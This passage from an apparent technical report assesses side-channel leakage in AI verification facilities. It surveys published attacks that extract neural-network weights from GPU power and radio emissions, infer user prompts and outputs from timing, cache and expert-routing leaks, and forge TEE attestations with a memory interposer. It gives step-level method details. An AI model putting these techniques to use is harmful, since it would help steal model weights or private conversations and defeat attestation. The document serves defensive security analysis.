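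Suppose a secret weight is either 3 or 4 and that the chip's power draw rises with the number of ones in the product it stores. For the inputs 5, 6 and 7, a weight of 3 gives 15, 18 and 21, which contain four, two and three ones in binary. A weight of 4 gives 20, 24 and 28, which contain two, two and three. If the chip draws the most power on the first input, the weight is 3.

On a real chip, thousands of other bits switch at the same moment, so the attacker needs many traces. For every guess g, the attacker predicts the power draw hᵢ(g) for each trace i and calculates how well the predictions correlate with the measured values tᵢ:

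ρ(g) = corr(h₁(g), …, h_N(g); t₁, …, t_N)

With enough traces, the right guess has the highest correlation. A wrong guess still has a correlation of about 1/√N by chance, where N is the number of traces. For the right guess's correlation, ρ, to be four times that, the attacker needs about 16/ρ² traces. A correlation of 0.5 takes 64 traces and a correlation of 0.001 takes 16 million, so noise, which lowers the correlation, can greatly increase the number of traces needed.

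A chip cannot add up the products of a network's many weights and inputs in one instruction, so it keeps a running total, sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ, and stores each new total in a register. An attacker who knows the total so far and the next input has to guess only the next weight. Nine 16-bit weights have 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations, but guessing them one at a time takes at most 9 × 65,536, or about 590,000, guesses.

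The method only works if the attacker knows the inputs, the inputs vary, and the weight stays the same while the attacker collects traces. The inputs to the second layer are the outputs of the first, so the attacker has to recover the model layer by layer. The attacker also has to find out when the chip stores each total. Researchers usually learn this by loading weights they chose onto a device of the same type.

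### Weights from small chips

The Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and robots, seems to have been the first GPU from which researchers extracted a neural network's weights through a physical side channel. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) ran a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, with random weights on the device. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture, has an identical device to practise on, and can open the target. They removed the heatsink and placed a probe between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit. After collecting traces for ten days, they recovered 9,564 of the network's several million parameters (well under 1%), all from the first two layers, using at most 20 million traces for each.

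Once the traces were ready, the calculation took about six minutes per weight, or 40 days on one machine for 9,564 weights. The work is easy to split among machines, but at the same speed, the model with 70 billion weights from the previous section would take 100,000 machines eight years. Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to extract all of their own, much smaller network, but that a well-funded company or state could do it.

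They had less success on the Jetson Orin Nano, a newer device with 1,024 processor cores instead of 128. They recovered 316 weights of 8 bits each from the first layer, using about 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most. From the second layer on, this chip adds four products before it stores a total, so an attacker has to guess four weights together, from 2³² combinations. Attackers who can choose the inputs can set three of the four inputs to zero and recover one weight at a time. The researchers showed this on a separate single-layer network, but did not establish whether it works in the deeper layers of a larger one.

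Large models run mostly on Tensor Cores, units in Nvidia's GPUs that multiply small matrices in one instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked these units on the same Orin Nano, again with a probe close to the chip and with chosen inputs. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a network with only two layers. They give both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces.

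Kraken improved on the BarraCUDA attack by predicting the combined power draw of a group of threads, the small computations that a GPU runs side by side. BarraCUDA modelled a single thread, so the other threads counted as noise. But a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group use the same weight at the same moment with different inputs, so predicting their combined draw turned part of that noise into signal. A GPU also uses the same weight several times in one run, and combining three of these moments cut the number of traces to about 10,000 for one of the weights. This weakens the common argument that GPUs are safe because they run so many computations at once.

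In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer traces on a far simpler device. They used a profiled attack, which learns from examples what each value looks like in the signal instead of assuming a formula. They recorded 50,000 traces with known weights and calculated the typical power draw at five moments for each possible number of 1 bits in the product. They recovered an unknown weight, correct to all 32 bits, in 99% of attempts with 171 traces and in every attempt with 263 or more.

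Training often keeps weights in 32 bits, and the result shows that this precision does not by itself protect them. The rest of the set-up was very different from an AI data center. The device was a microcontroller running at 7.37 megahertz, about 1/350 of a modern GPU's clock speed, and it did floating-point arithmetic in software, one step at a time. The correlation between its power draw and the data reached 0.93. Fillo and colleagues recovered one weight out of 67, the first one the chip used. They learned the patterns on the same board they attacked, and they list transfer to other devices as future work.

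### Weights from one metre away

All of these attacks need direct access to the device, either to place a probe close to the circuit or to measure its power draw. Kraken also describes measurements with an antenna and a software radio, without modifying the GPU. The antenna stood behind a pane of glass, 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, running the public language model Llama 3.2 1B. The setup recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in total. Averaging 500 repeats of the same input reduces random noise by a factor of about 22.

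This GPU adds eight products before it stores a total. The researchers assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 plausible values. They did this for one weight in each of three matrices. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

In a secret model the other seven weights would also be secret. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight, and would have to hold the other seven inputs constant. Holding those inputs constant is difficult in a language model, because it turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and an outside attacker cannot set those numbers individually. The Kraken team call the far-field attack a proof of concept and say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical. The experiment still matters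 for a replay facility because it shows that some information about the weights reaches an antenna a metre away.

### Recognising a model is much easier than copying it

A model's structure shapes the signal for milliseconds or seconds, whereas a single weight affects it for less than a nanosecond at a time, so much cruder equipment can detect the structure. In the RTX 4090 recordings, each generated token appeared as a separate burst, so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches took visibly longer, although not in proportion to their size.

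Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used Nvidia's own monitoring software instead of a probe to read the power draw and temperature of an A40, a data-center GPU, about seven times a second. The software needs no administrator rights, and its readings come from the physical GPU even when a cloud provider has divided that GPU among several customers. The researchers assumed the attacker was one of those customers.

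The researchers collected 100 two-minute traces from each of eight public language models, which came from four families, and trained a small neural network to tell the models apart. The network identified the right family 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. Within a family, it always identified the right number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to each other). It still identified the right family 89% of the time when another program was running on the same GPU.

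Half of the eight models belong to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would be right 50% of the time. The classifier also chose only among models it had seen in training, with the GPU cooled to the same starting temperature each time. The results are enough to confirm that a prover is running a known model. They are much weaker evidence that someone could work out an unpublished architecture, although an attacker could build many candidate models and look for the closest match.

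When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem, Nvidia replied that customers with sensitive workloads should disable the readings. A replay facility can do the same, but a meter on its power cable could provide similar data, because changes slow enough to show up at seven readings a second pass through any filter that lets in mains power. The power and temperature sensors that Baker and colleagues propose inspectors bring by agreement could also provide such data. Using a slow, coarse meter would protect the weights quite well, but its readings could still reveal which kind of model is running.

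Radio emission reveals a neural network's structure from farther away. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) used GPU emissions to identify networks at a distance and through obstacles. In 2026 researchers from KAIST in South Korea, the National University of Singapore and Zhejiang University presented ModelSpy, a system that does this through walls. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives its range as up to six metres, with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. According to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, it reconstructed the layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy. Both figures are best cases for ordinary walls, and a replay room would presumably have a shielded enclosure.

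Other AI chips leak information too. Researchers at NC State worked out a model's architecture by placing a probe on top of a TPU, Google's AI chip. One of them said the technique should work on many devices, as long as the attacker can access the device while it runs the model and has another with the same specifications.

An attacker can recognise a model's structure without knowing the inputs or any of the weights. The attacker also needs few repetitions, and a replay of a few hundred training steps repeats nearly the same pattern a few hundred times. None of these groups recorded training, but a prover that wants to keep its architecture secret should expect this kind of leak unless it blocks the signal.

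### Which conditions a replay would meet

Weights are harder to get from a replay because the published attacks depend on conditions the attacker would not control. The table compares three kinds of replay.

| Condition | Training segment, replayed once | Same segment, replayed many times | Checks on the output of a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay the same across traces | No, they change at every step | Yes, if the attacker compares the same step across repeats | Yes |
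| Inputs vary | Yes, within each batch | Yes, but every repeat uses the same ones | Yes |
| Attacker knows the inputs | No | No | Only if the attacker wrote them |
| Attacker owns an identical device | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The last row favours the verifier. The verifier will often supply or vet the replay hardware, so it can keep a copy at home and practise on it indefinitely.

Secret inputs are the strongest obstacle in training. The verifier receives only hashes of the training data, so it cannot predict the power draw for any guess at the weights. Even if it knew the text because the batch came from a public website, it would not know the embeddings that enter the first layer, which are themselves secret weights if the prover trained the model from scratch. If the prover started from a public model, however, the embeddings may be public, and approximate values for all the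 other weights are public too. The Kraken paper (Horvath et al.) considers this case, in which the attacker needs only the small set of weights that the developer added.

The changing weights are only a partial obstacle, because they stay fixed while the chips process the whole batch in each step. If a batch contains a million tokens, each weight in an attention layer takes part in about a million multiplications before it changes, and all of them leave some mark on the signal. Kraken combined the signal from three such multiplications per trace, and nobody has published an attempt to combine thousands. Weights also tend to change only slightly in one step, so an attack that needs only their leading digits might be able to pool measurements from several steps.

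Replaying one segment repeatedly helps the attacker only by averaging out noise. Five hundred repeats would reduce the noise 22-fold, as in the RTX 4090 experiment, while three would reduce it by a factor of 1.7. An honest verifier rarely has reason to replay a segment more than a few times, so a low limit on repeats would hinder it little.

Checks on a finished model come closest to the laboratory conditions. The weights are the same in every check, and if the facility regenerates the text one token at a time, each token is a separate pass through the model. Three thousand checks on answers of 8,000 tokens each would produce 24 million passes, more than the largest number of traces the BarraCUDA attack needed for a weight. The verifier would not know the content of other customers' conversations, but it may be able to use the model as a customer and later challenge some of its own conversations.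 The prover could prevent this by having the facility pick the records at random, or by limiting how many checks use the same model.

### Secret text on a known model

When the developer has published the weights, the secrets to protect are the training data or the customers' conversations. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, using a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, to run the same Llama model on its ordinary processor. They placed a probe on the underside of the circuit board and recorded the last calculation before the model picks its next token. They collected 120,750 traces in which they knew the word and used 70% of them to train a system to recognise 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV". On traces held back from training, it identified 97.2% of the words correctly, compared with 2% for guessing.

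They also estimated the internal numbers from which the model calculates its next word, then used the public weights to turn these into a word. For words the system had not seen in training, the right one was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. They could also reconstruct the rough meaning of the user's prompt from the same numbers.

Weights recur in every trace, but a customer's sentence may pass through the facility only once, so an attacker has to recognise it from a single recording. Alhalawani and colleagues show that this is possible on a small processor. They made the task easier by fixing the processor's clock speed and having the computer send a signal that marked the right moment during trace collection. They do not assume that a real attacker would have this signal.

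The attack relies on the model generating one token at a time, which gives each token its own stretch of the measured signal. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so their signals overlap. The facility can also process tokens together when it checks recorded text, by passing the whole text through the model at once and comparing the model's predictions with the recorded words. This would probably leak less about the text than generating it again.

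### What a data center changes

Nvidia GPUs group their processor cores into blocks. The Jetson Nano has one block and the Orin Nano has eight, while the H100, a common data-center GPU, has 132. An antenna that receives all the blocks also receives all their noise. If each block on an H100 adds the same amount of independent noise and only one uses the weight that the attacker wants, the correlation falls by a factor of √132, or about 11. The attacker then needs 132 times as many traces, or about 40 million instead of 300,000. If all the blocks use the same weight and the attacker knows all their inputs, the attacker can predict their combined power draw, as the Kraken team did for a group of threads, and in principle the correlation falls little. Large models usually spread their weights over several chips, so a replay is closer to the first, harder case.

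Horvath and colleagues expect the BarraCUDA attack to extend to data-center GPUs, with several probes and at a higher cost. In a replay room, someone would have to mount these probes on an opened machine while the prover's guards watch. Equipment the verifier brings for another purpose could stand a metre from the processors without attracting attention, but the verifier would need a way to get its recordings out of the room.

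The power cable is a poor source of information about individual weights. The filters described by MIRI let through a band of roughly 10 kilohertz, and a signal in that band can change value about 20,000 times a second. Each value is an average over 50 microseconds, during which a GPU running at 2.5 gigahertz completes about 125,000 clock cycles, each with thousands of multiplications. The length of a training step or the difference between two layers can still be detectable after this averaging, but the effect of one weight on one register almost certainly is not.

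None of the groups above extracted weights from a data-center GPU, from a model spread over several chips, or from a training run, in which the chips also calculate gradients and update the weights. In their survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out that new types of AI chip reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels. A replay facility that opens in a few years would probably use chips for which nobody has published measurements.

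The two sides could measure the facility themselves before any secret enters it, with a test that most of these groups used to look for leaks. They would run a dummy model many times with one weight fixed, and many times with that weight set at random, while recording the signal outside the room. At each moment in the recording they would compare the two averages:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

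Here m is the average signal in each group, s² its variance and n the number of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Kraken used this test to detect a single weight of the model on the RTX 4090, with 300,000 traces and the antenna 25 centimetres away. The test takes much less work than trying to steal a model because nobody has to carry out an attack. A negative result covers only the antenna, position and number of traces that the testers tried, and an opponent may have a better antenna and more time.

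## Experiments on timing and memory access

An attacker can also learn about a computation from how long it runs and which parts of memory it reads. Both depend on the work the program is doing, and other software on the same machine can often measure them. Researchers have used such measurements to identify models on neighbouring GPUs and to reconstruct most of the text a model was generating. Most of these attacks need a spy program running on the same or nearby hardware, which a replay facility can refuse to run, but hiding how long a replay takes is harder.

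### Who could observe what

Running time grows with the number of operations and the amount of data that moves between chips. The verifier can always measure some of this time, because it knows when it issued the challenge and when the verdict came out.

A cache is a small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it used recently. When two programs share a cache, each pushes out some of the other's data. A spy program can time its own reads, which are slower when its data has been pushed out, and so estimate how much of the cache the other program used.

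The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory chips. A device on the bus can record every transfer, including the address, which identifies a place in memory. Encrypting the data hides its content but usually leaves the order of the addresses visible.

The host operator, whoever controls a machine's operating system, can observe more than an ordinary program can. It can read the performance counters, which count events inside the processor, and interrupt a program at chosen moments. It also allocates memory in blocks called pages, often 4 kilobytes each, and can find out which pages a program uses. In a replay facility, the host operator could be the verifier, which would run all the computers under Baker and colleagues' proposal and some of them under Cankaya's.

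### What the order of addresses gives away

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of dense matrices, and the chip uses every entry. It reads the weights in the same order regardless of their values or the text. Timing and memory addresses therefore depend on the number of layers, the size of the matrices and the length of the text, and hardly at all on the values of the weights or the words in the text.

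The early attacks mostly recovered a network's structure. *Cache Telepathy*, by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), did so through a processor's shared cache. *Leaky DNN*, from the same year, recovered the dimensions of layers from delays when a GPU switches between two users' programs. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe work in which researchers recovered both architecture and parameters from the memory accesses of chips that encrypt their memory. Some chips skip multiplications by zero to save time, which makes the running time depend on the data. One attack used this to predict how a network had classified its input.

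Several other parts of a language model also depend on the data:

- **Embedding lookups.** The model reads each token's embedding from one row of a table, so the address identifies the token. If a row holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, it fills two 4-kilobyte pages, and a host operator who sees only the pages can still name the token. With the 2-megabyte pages common on GPUs, the page narrows the token down to 256 candidates.
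- **Detokenization,** the conversion of tokens back into text, also uses a table. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the output of a language model from cache traces of this step. A replay facility can avoid it by comparing token numbers directly.
- **Length and early stopping.** A model stops writing when it produces an end marker, so the running time shows the length of the reply. In training, developers usually pack text into sequences of equal length, which removes most of this variation.
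- **Mixture-of-experts routing.** Many large models contain groups of subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Which experts a token uses depends on its meaning.

The most detailed results concern expert routing. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so the choices across all layers nearly identify the token.

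A spy program ran on the same GPU as a mixture-of-experts model. Before each token, it read 4 gigabytes of its own data to clear the GPU's record of recently used memory pages. After the token, it timed a read of one weight from each region where the experts were stored. A fast read meant that the model had just used that expert. The program identified 94.3% of the active experts, and the researchers used them to reconstruct 82.5% of the model's output. A similar attack on a CPU reconstructed 92.8%.

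A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the spy program can measure only how many tokens went to each expert. When prompts were short and followed a known template, these counts identified a patient's illness from a list of 116 in 99.8% of cases. For free text, even exact counts identified the illness in 57% of short prompts and 69% of longer ones. Guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

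These attacks require thousands of practice runs with known text on the same model. A verifier cannot do these runs on a secret model unless the facility runs texts the verifier chooses. The danger is therefore greatest for customers' conversations with a public model. Ding and colleagues did not test training, where one step may process a million tokens. A verifier could then probably learn little about any single document from the counts, but might learn how much of the batch is code, for example.

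*GATEBLEED* (2025) inferred the routing with 100% accuracy from the way an Intel processor switches its matrix unit off to save power. Its test model had only two experts, and perfect accuracy required one to be at least eight layers deeper than the other. DeepSeek's experts are all the same size, so this result carries over poorly to them.

### Listening in on neighbouring GPUs

Nvidia connects GPUs with fast links called NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program that repeatedly copied 256 bytes across a link and timed each copy. The copies took longer while another program used the link, and even a 4-byte transfer by that program could add more than 10% to the copy time.

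The researchers recorded 18 programs, 50 times each, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Ten trained neural networks, so this experiment is closer to a replay than most in the previous section. On Google's cloud, timing alone gave an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 97% with two GPUs and 73% with eight. Adding Nvidia's performance counters raised the eight-GPU score to 85%.

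As with the Energon experiment, the classifier could only identify programs it had been trained on. The networks were also small, and the GPUs were P100s and V100s, which Nvidia released in 2016 and 2017. Zhang and colleagues left newer versions of the link, and the switches that now connect many GPUs, for future work.

The researchers also found that separating customers did not stop the leak. Two customers with their own virtual machines and GPUs could still share an unused link, and one could install an old driver that left the counters readable. The researchers used this access to recognise which of 50 cartoon characters the other customer was drawing, with an F1 score above 88%.

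Newer hardware has similar problems. *PAGE404* (2026) examines Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts memory accesses to decide which pages to move closer to the GPU, and customers on separate partitions of the GPU share those counters. The researchers used the counters to identify language models and measure the lengths of their inputs and outputs.

NVLink can also serve as a covert channel. The sender copies data to signal a one and stays idle to signal a zero, and the receiver reads these bits by timing its own copies. Zhang and colleagues reached 70.6 kilobits per second, with errors in 4.8% of the bits. At that speed, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about three months to transfer. A replay facility would therefore be safer if it kept the machine that releases the verdict off the links between the machines that hold the secrets.

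### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

Chat services usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a small constant, so an eavesdropper can see the sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the subject of a conversation. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 phrasings repeated 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on phrasings the classifiers had not seen.

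For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means perfect separation of the two groups. Scores were 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models, perhaps because these services send several tokens at a time.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper would find 5–20% of conversations about money laundering without any false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. I think the evidence is too thin to support the claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated question in 10,000 has about a 30% chance of flagging none among 11,716. If it caught 10% of the money-laundering conversations, it would raise about ten false alarms for each one.

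The researchers tried adding random padding, grouping tokens and inserting extra packets. Each measure made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it.

The prover's data center sends out a stream of replies that can be analysed, unlike a replay facility that releases one verdict at the end. If the hashing devices that Cankaya wants on the data center's network cables also recorded packet sizes and times, the verifier could learn what customers talk about without decrypting anything. The prover would need assurance that the devices keep only the hashes.

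### Attacks on encrypted memory

Confidential computing, which processor makers sell, might let the prover use a machine that the verifier operates. The processor runs a program in an isolated area, a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts what the program writes to memory. It also signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running. A prover could check the attestation before sending its weights. Nvidia's GPUs can be part of this arrangement, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a recent version that also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs.

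RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that this is wrong for current server processors from Intel and AMD. They built an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and copies the signals. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with an earlier figure of about $170,000. Their attack on Intel's processors went as follows:

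1. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An observer can therefore recognise repeated data without decrypting it.
2. The interposer could watch only one of the machine's 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.
3. They controlled when the protected program ran and kept emptying the cache, which forced the processor to fetch the data from memory again.
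4. They had the machine sign an attestation. The signing code uses a few bits of the secret key at a time to choose an entry from a table. By matching the encrypted entry to the encrypted table, the researchers learned those bits. One signature gave them the whole key.
5. With the key, they could sign false attestations that passed as genuine.

They then ran work on an unprotected GPU while passing Nvidia's attestation check with an attestation from a different computer. A prover who relied on that check would have sent its weights to an unprotected machine. The attack also works against the verifier, because a prover with access to the machine could forge an attestation that the verifier relies on to trust a result.

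The interposer did not read a model's weights directly, because a GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor, out of reach of a device on an ordinary memory module. The attacker also needs physical access and control of the operating system, but a verifier who supplies and runs the machines has both. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption on current chips with an update, and that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products protect against. Gloria Z (2026) calls these attacks "relatively low-hanging fruit" for states checking a treaty in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

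Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, using only software. Compromising the processor also endangers the GPU, because the protected program on the processor has full power to configure the GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

A host operator can learn something even if the encryption holds. In *TDXdown* (2024), Wilke and colleagues stepped through a program in Intel's protected environment one instruction at a time and counted the instructions. Gloria Z notes that memory access patterns stay visible and that performance counters have revealed secrets on AMD processors. A verifier might want those counters to check declared work, so the two sides would have to choose whether to let the verifier read them.

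### What a stopwatch reveals

Training a dense language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to calculate the corrections. A replay of duration t on G GPUs, each capable of F operations per second, can therefore include at most GFt operations, which limits the size of the model:

N × T ≤ GFt / 6

Suppose the room has 64 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the replay takes one hour. The GPUs can perform at most 64 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600, or about 2.3 × 10²⁰, operations. At 6 operations per weight per token, N × T is at most 3.8 × 10¹⁹, where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens in the segment. If the verifier knows that the segment has 100 steps of a million tokens each, T is 10⁸ and the model has at most 384 billion weights.

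The true figure is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Zhang and colleagues mention that training Meta's LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, took 2,048 A100 GPUs 21 days. At their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, those GPUs could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens needed about 5.5 × 10²³, or 47% of that. If the verifier assumes the replay ran at 30–50% of peak speed, it can place the replayed model between 115 and 192 billion weights. For a verifier that started with a range from 1 billion to 10 trillion, this narrows the range from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 1.7.

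A verifier that owns identical machines can do better by timing dummy models of different sizes and looking for one that also takes an hour. Startup and weight loading add time unrelated to training, but this matters less in a long replay. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a training verification method that can replay 2,000 steps at a time.

If the number of tokens is secret, the verifier can learn only the product of the number of weights and the number of tokens from the duration. A model with 38 billion weights and a billion tokens takes as long as one with 380 billion weights and 100 million tokens. The verifier could tell these cases apart if it also knew how long the facility took to load and hash the checkpoint, which depends only on the number of weights. A power meter might show when loading ends and training begins.

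The estimate is also less accurate for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 16.4 billion weights but uses only 2.8 billion for each token, so estimating its size from the duration would give about a sixth of the real size.

### One job on dedicated machines

Running only one job at a time, on machines that do nothing else, removes the channels that depend on a neighbour.

| What leaks | Who can observe it | With one job on dedicated machines |
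|---|---|---|
| Delays in shared caches and GPU links | Another program | Gone, unless monitoring software runs alongside the job |
| Performance counters, pages used, instruction counts | Host operator | Remains if the verifier operates the machines |
| Memory addresses and repeated encrypted data | Device on the bus | Remains if the verifier supplied or could open the machines |
| Packet sizes and pauses | Device on a network cable | Remains on cables between the facility's machines |
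| Total duration | Anyone who knows when the replay started and ended | Remains unless the facility releases verdicts at fixed times |

The prover can try to stop a recording made by the host operator or a device on the bus from leaving the room, but the duration leaves with the verdict.

Dedicated machines may be impractical in Cankaya's plan for millions of checks a day, because GPUs process text much faster when they handle many conversations together. Chat services also save work by reusing calculations for prompts that begin with the same words. McDonald and Bar Or describe research by Zheng and colleagues, who worked out what other customers had asked such a service by sending it prompts and measuring which ones came back faster. A verifier that can get its own conversations into the queue for checking might do the same in a replay facility if it learns how long each check takes. The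 facility can prevent this by clearing its stored calculations after every check, but it then has to do more work.

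## What logged errors, losses and activations reveal

A replay facility can also leak information through the numbers it deliberately reports. It reaches a verdict by comparing two large sets of numbers, and a verifier may want more than a pass or fail, such as how close a failed check came to passing. The facility could then release the size of the error, or a log of the error in every weight. It could also report quantities that developers routinely record during training, such as the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted its text. Researchers have used several such quantities to recover training text or details of a model's design, mostly from small models and with information a verifier would lack.

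### Why two honest replays differ

Computers store fractions with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits a sum of thousands of products among its cores, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip, the software and the number of texts it processes together.

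In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same image network on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software and random seed. Final accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%, and the models' weights grew further apart during training. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results.

The differences are mostly predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya ran trained models on Nvidia GPUs and found only one source of real randomness. Some programs let the cores add their results to a total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. In his tests, this affected only certain models with weights compressed to integers.

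### Setting the tolerance

The threshold of the tolerance test has to be high enough to let these differences pass. The usual method is to replay honest work on many machines and pick a value above nearly all of the resulting distances.

Su and colleagues did this on ten GPUs with language, image and diffusion models. They compared gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, because later steps such as scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also used a profile of percentiles instead of a single distance, since a total can hide a large change to a few weights. Under fixed settings, their test wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. When they reused the same thresholds for other datasets and GPUs, the average was 0.055% and the worst case 1.1%. In 3,000 honest checks, the average rate would produce about two false failures and the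 worst-case rate about 33.

A more detailed comparison catches more cheating. The older proof-of-learning scheme, which compares weights by a single distance, missed some of Su and colleagues' attacks even when the verifier could check every training step. The percentile test caught all of them. A better test does not require a more detailed report, because the facility can make the comparison inside the room and release only the verdict.

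### What the size of an error gives away

An error is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so it is mostly rounding noise and contains very little of the numbers themselves. The noise still depends on those numbers in several ways.

Rounding error grows with the size of the number being rounded. In the 16-bit format common for language models (BF16), values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart and values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If a declared weight and its replayed version differ by one step, the error equals the spacing, and anyone who sees it can tell the weight's magnitude to within a factor of two. Larger errors reveal the magnitude less precisely, and exact matches reveal almost nothing about it.

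Su and colleagues found that honest gradient differences are typically large at the start of training and shrink afterwards, so the size of a single error could suggest whether a segment comes from early or late in a run. The threshold can also leak information if the two sides calibrate it on the secret model and the verifier learns its value.

The size of the error also depends on the equipment that produced the declared result. Cankaya roughly ranked the sources of difference. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the software for the attention layers and then the chip model. Batch size (the number of texts processed together) and the way the model is split across chips had smaller effects. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's software from different years changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. A verifier who knows the replay room's equipment could use the error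 to narrow down the prover's equipment, which might show what chips a rival state has obtained.

An observer may not need logs to identify the software and hardware running a model. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies the serving software, the attention software and the GPU from a model's prompts and replies alone. It covers 4 serving programs, 6 attention methods and 3 GPU types. Like the classifiers in the earlier sections, it picks from a short list of known systems, which is easier than describing an unknown one.

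### Making the replay exact

If a replay matched the declared result bit for bit, there would be no error to report, and the facility could compare hashes instead. Cankaya showed that this is possible for finished models without changing the prover's software, provided the prover records five things that affect the rounding. A verifier who receives this record therefore learns directly what it could only have guessed from an error log.

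| What the prover records | What it could tell a rival |
|---|---|
| Chip model | Which hardware the prover has |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | How far the developer compresses the model, even if the weights stay secret |
| How the model is split across chips | How many chips each copy needs, and so roughly what it costs to run |
| Software versions and custom code | The developer's own optimisations |
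| Batch size at every pass through the model | How busy the service is from moment to moment |

Of the factors that affect rounding, only batch size changes constantly. Cankaya kept one text fixed and varied the number of texts processed with it. The number of other texts often affected the fixed text's results, but their content never did. When the GPU processed a whole text at once, the effect vanished above about 4,000 tokens. Rounding differences could therefore reveal how many customers were sharing a chip but not what they wrote.

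To check his explanation, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values in one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a small public language model, for a 4,000-token sequence. He estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the sampling checks this way, so the replay room might not need GPUs. The program covers only Nvidia chips, and he did not extend it to mixture-of-experts models. All but one of the mixture-of-experts models he ran on GPUs gave identical results when repeated, and he traced the exception to the compression of its weights to 4-bit integers.

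He also didn't test training. Some programs that calculate gradients add results in the order they arrive, so a developer would have to replace those programs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of additions in software so that different GPUs produce the same results. On an A100, this slowed both training and running a Llama model with about a billion weights by around 60%. The slowdown for large matrix multiplications alone was under 30%.

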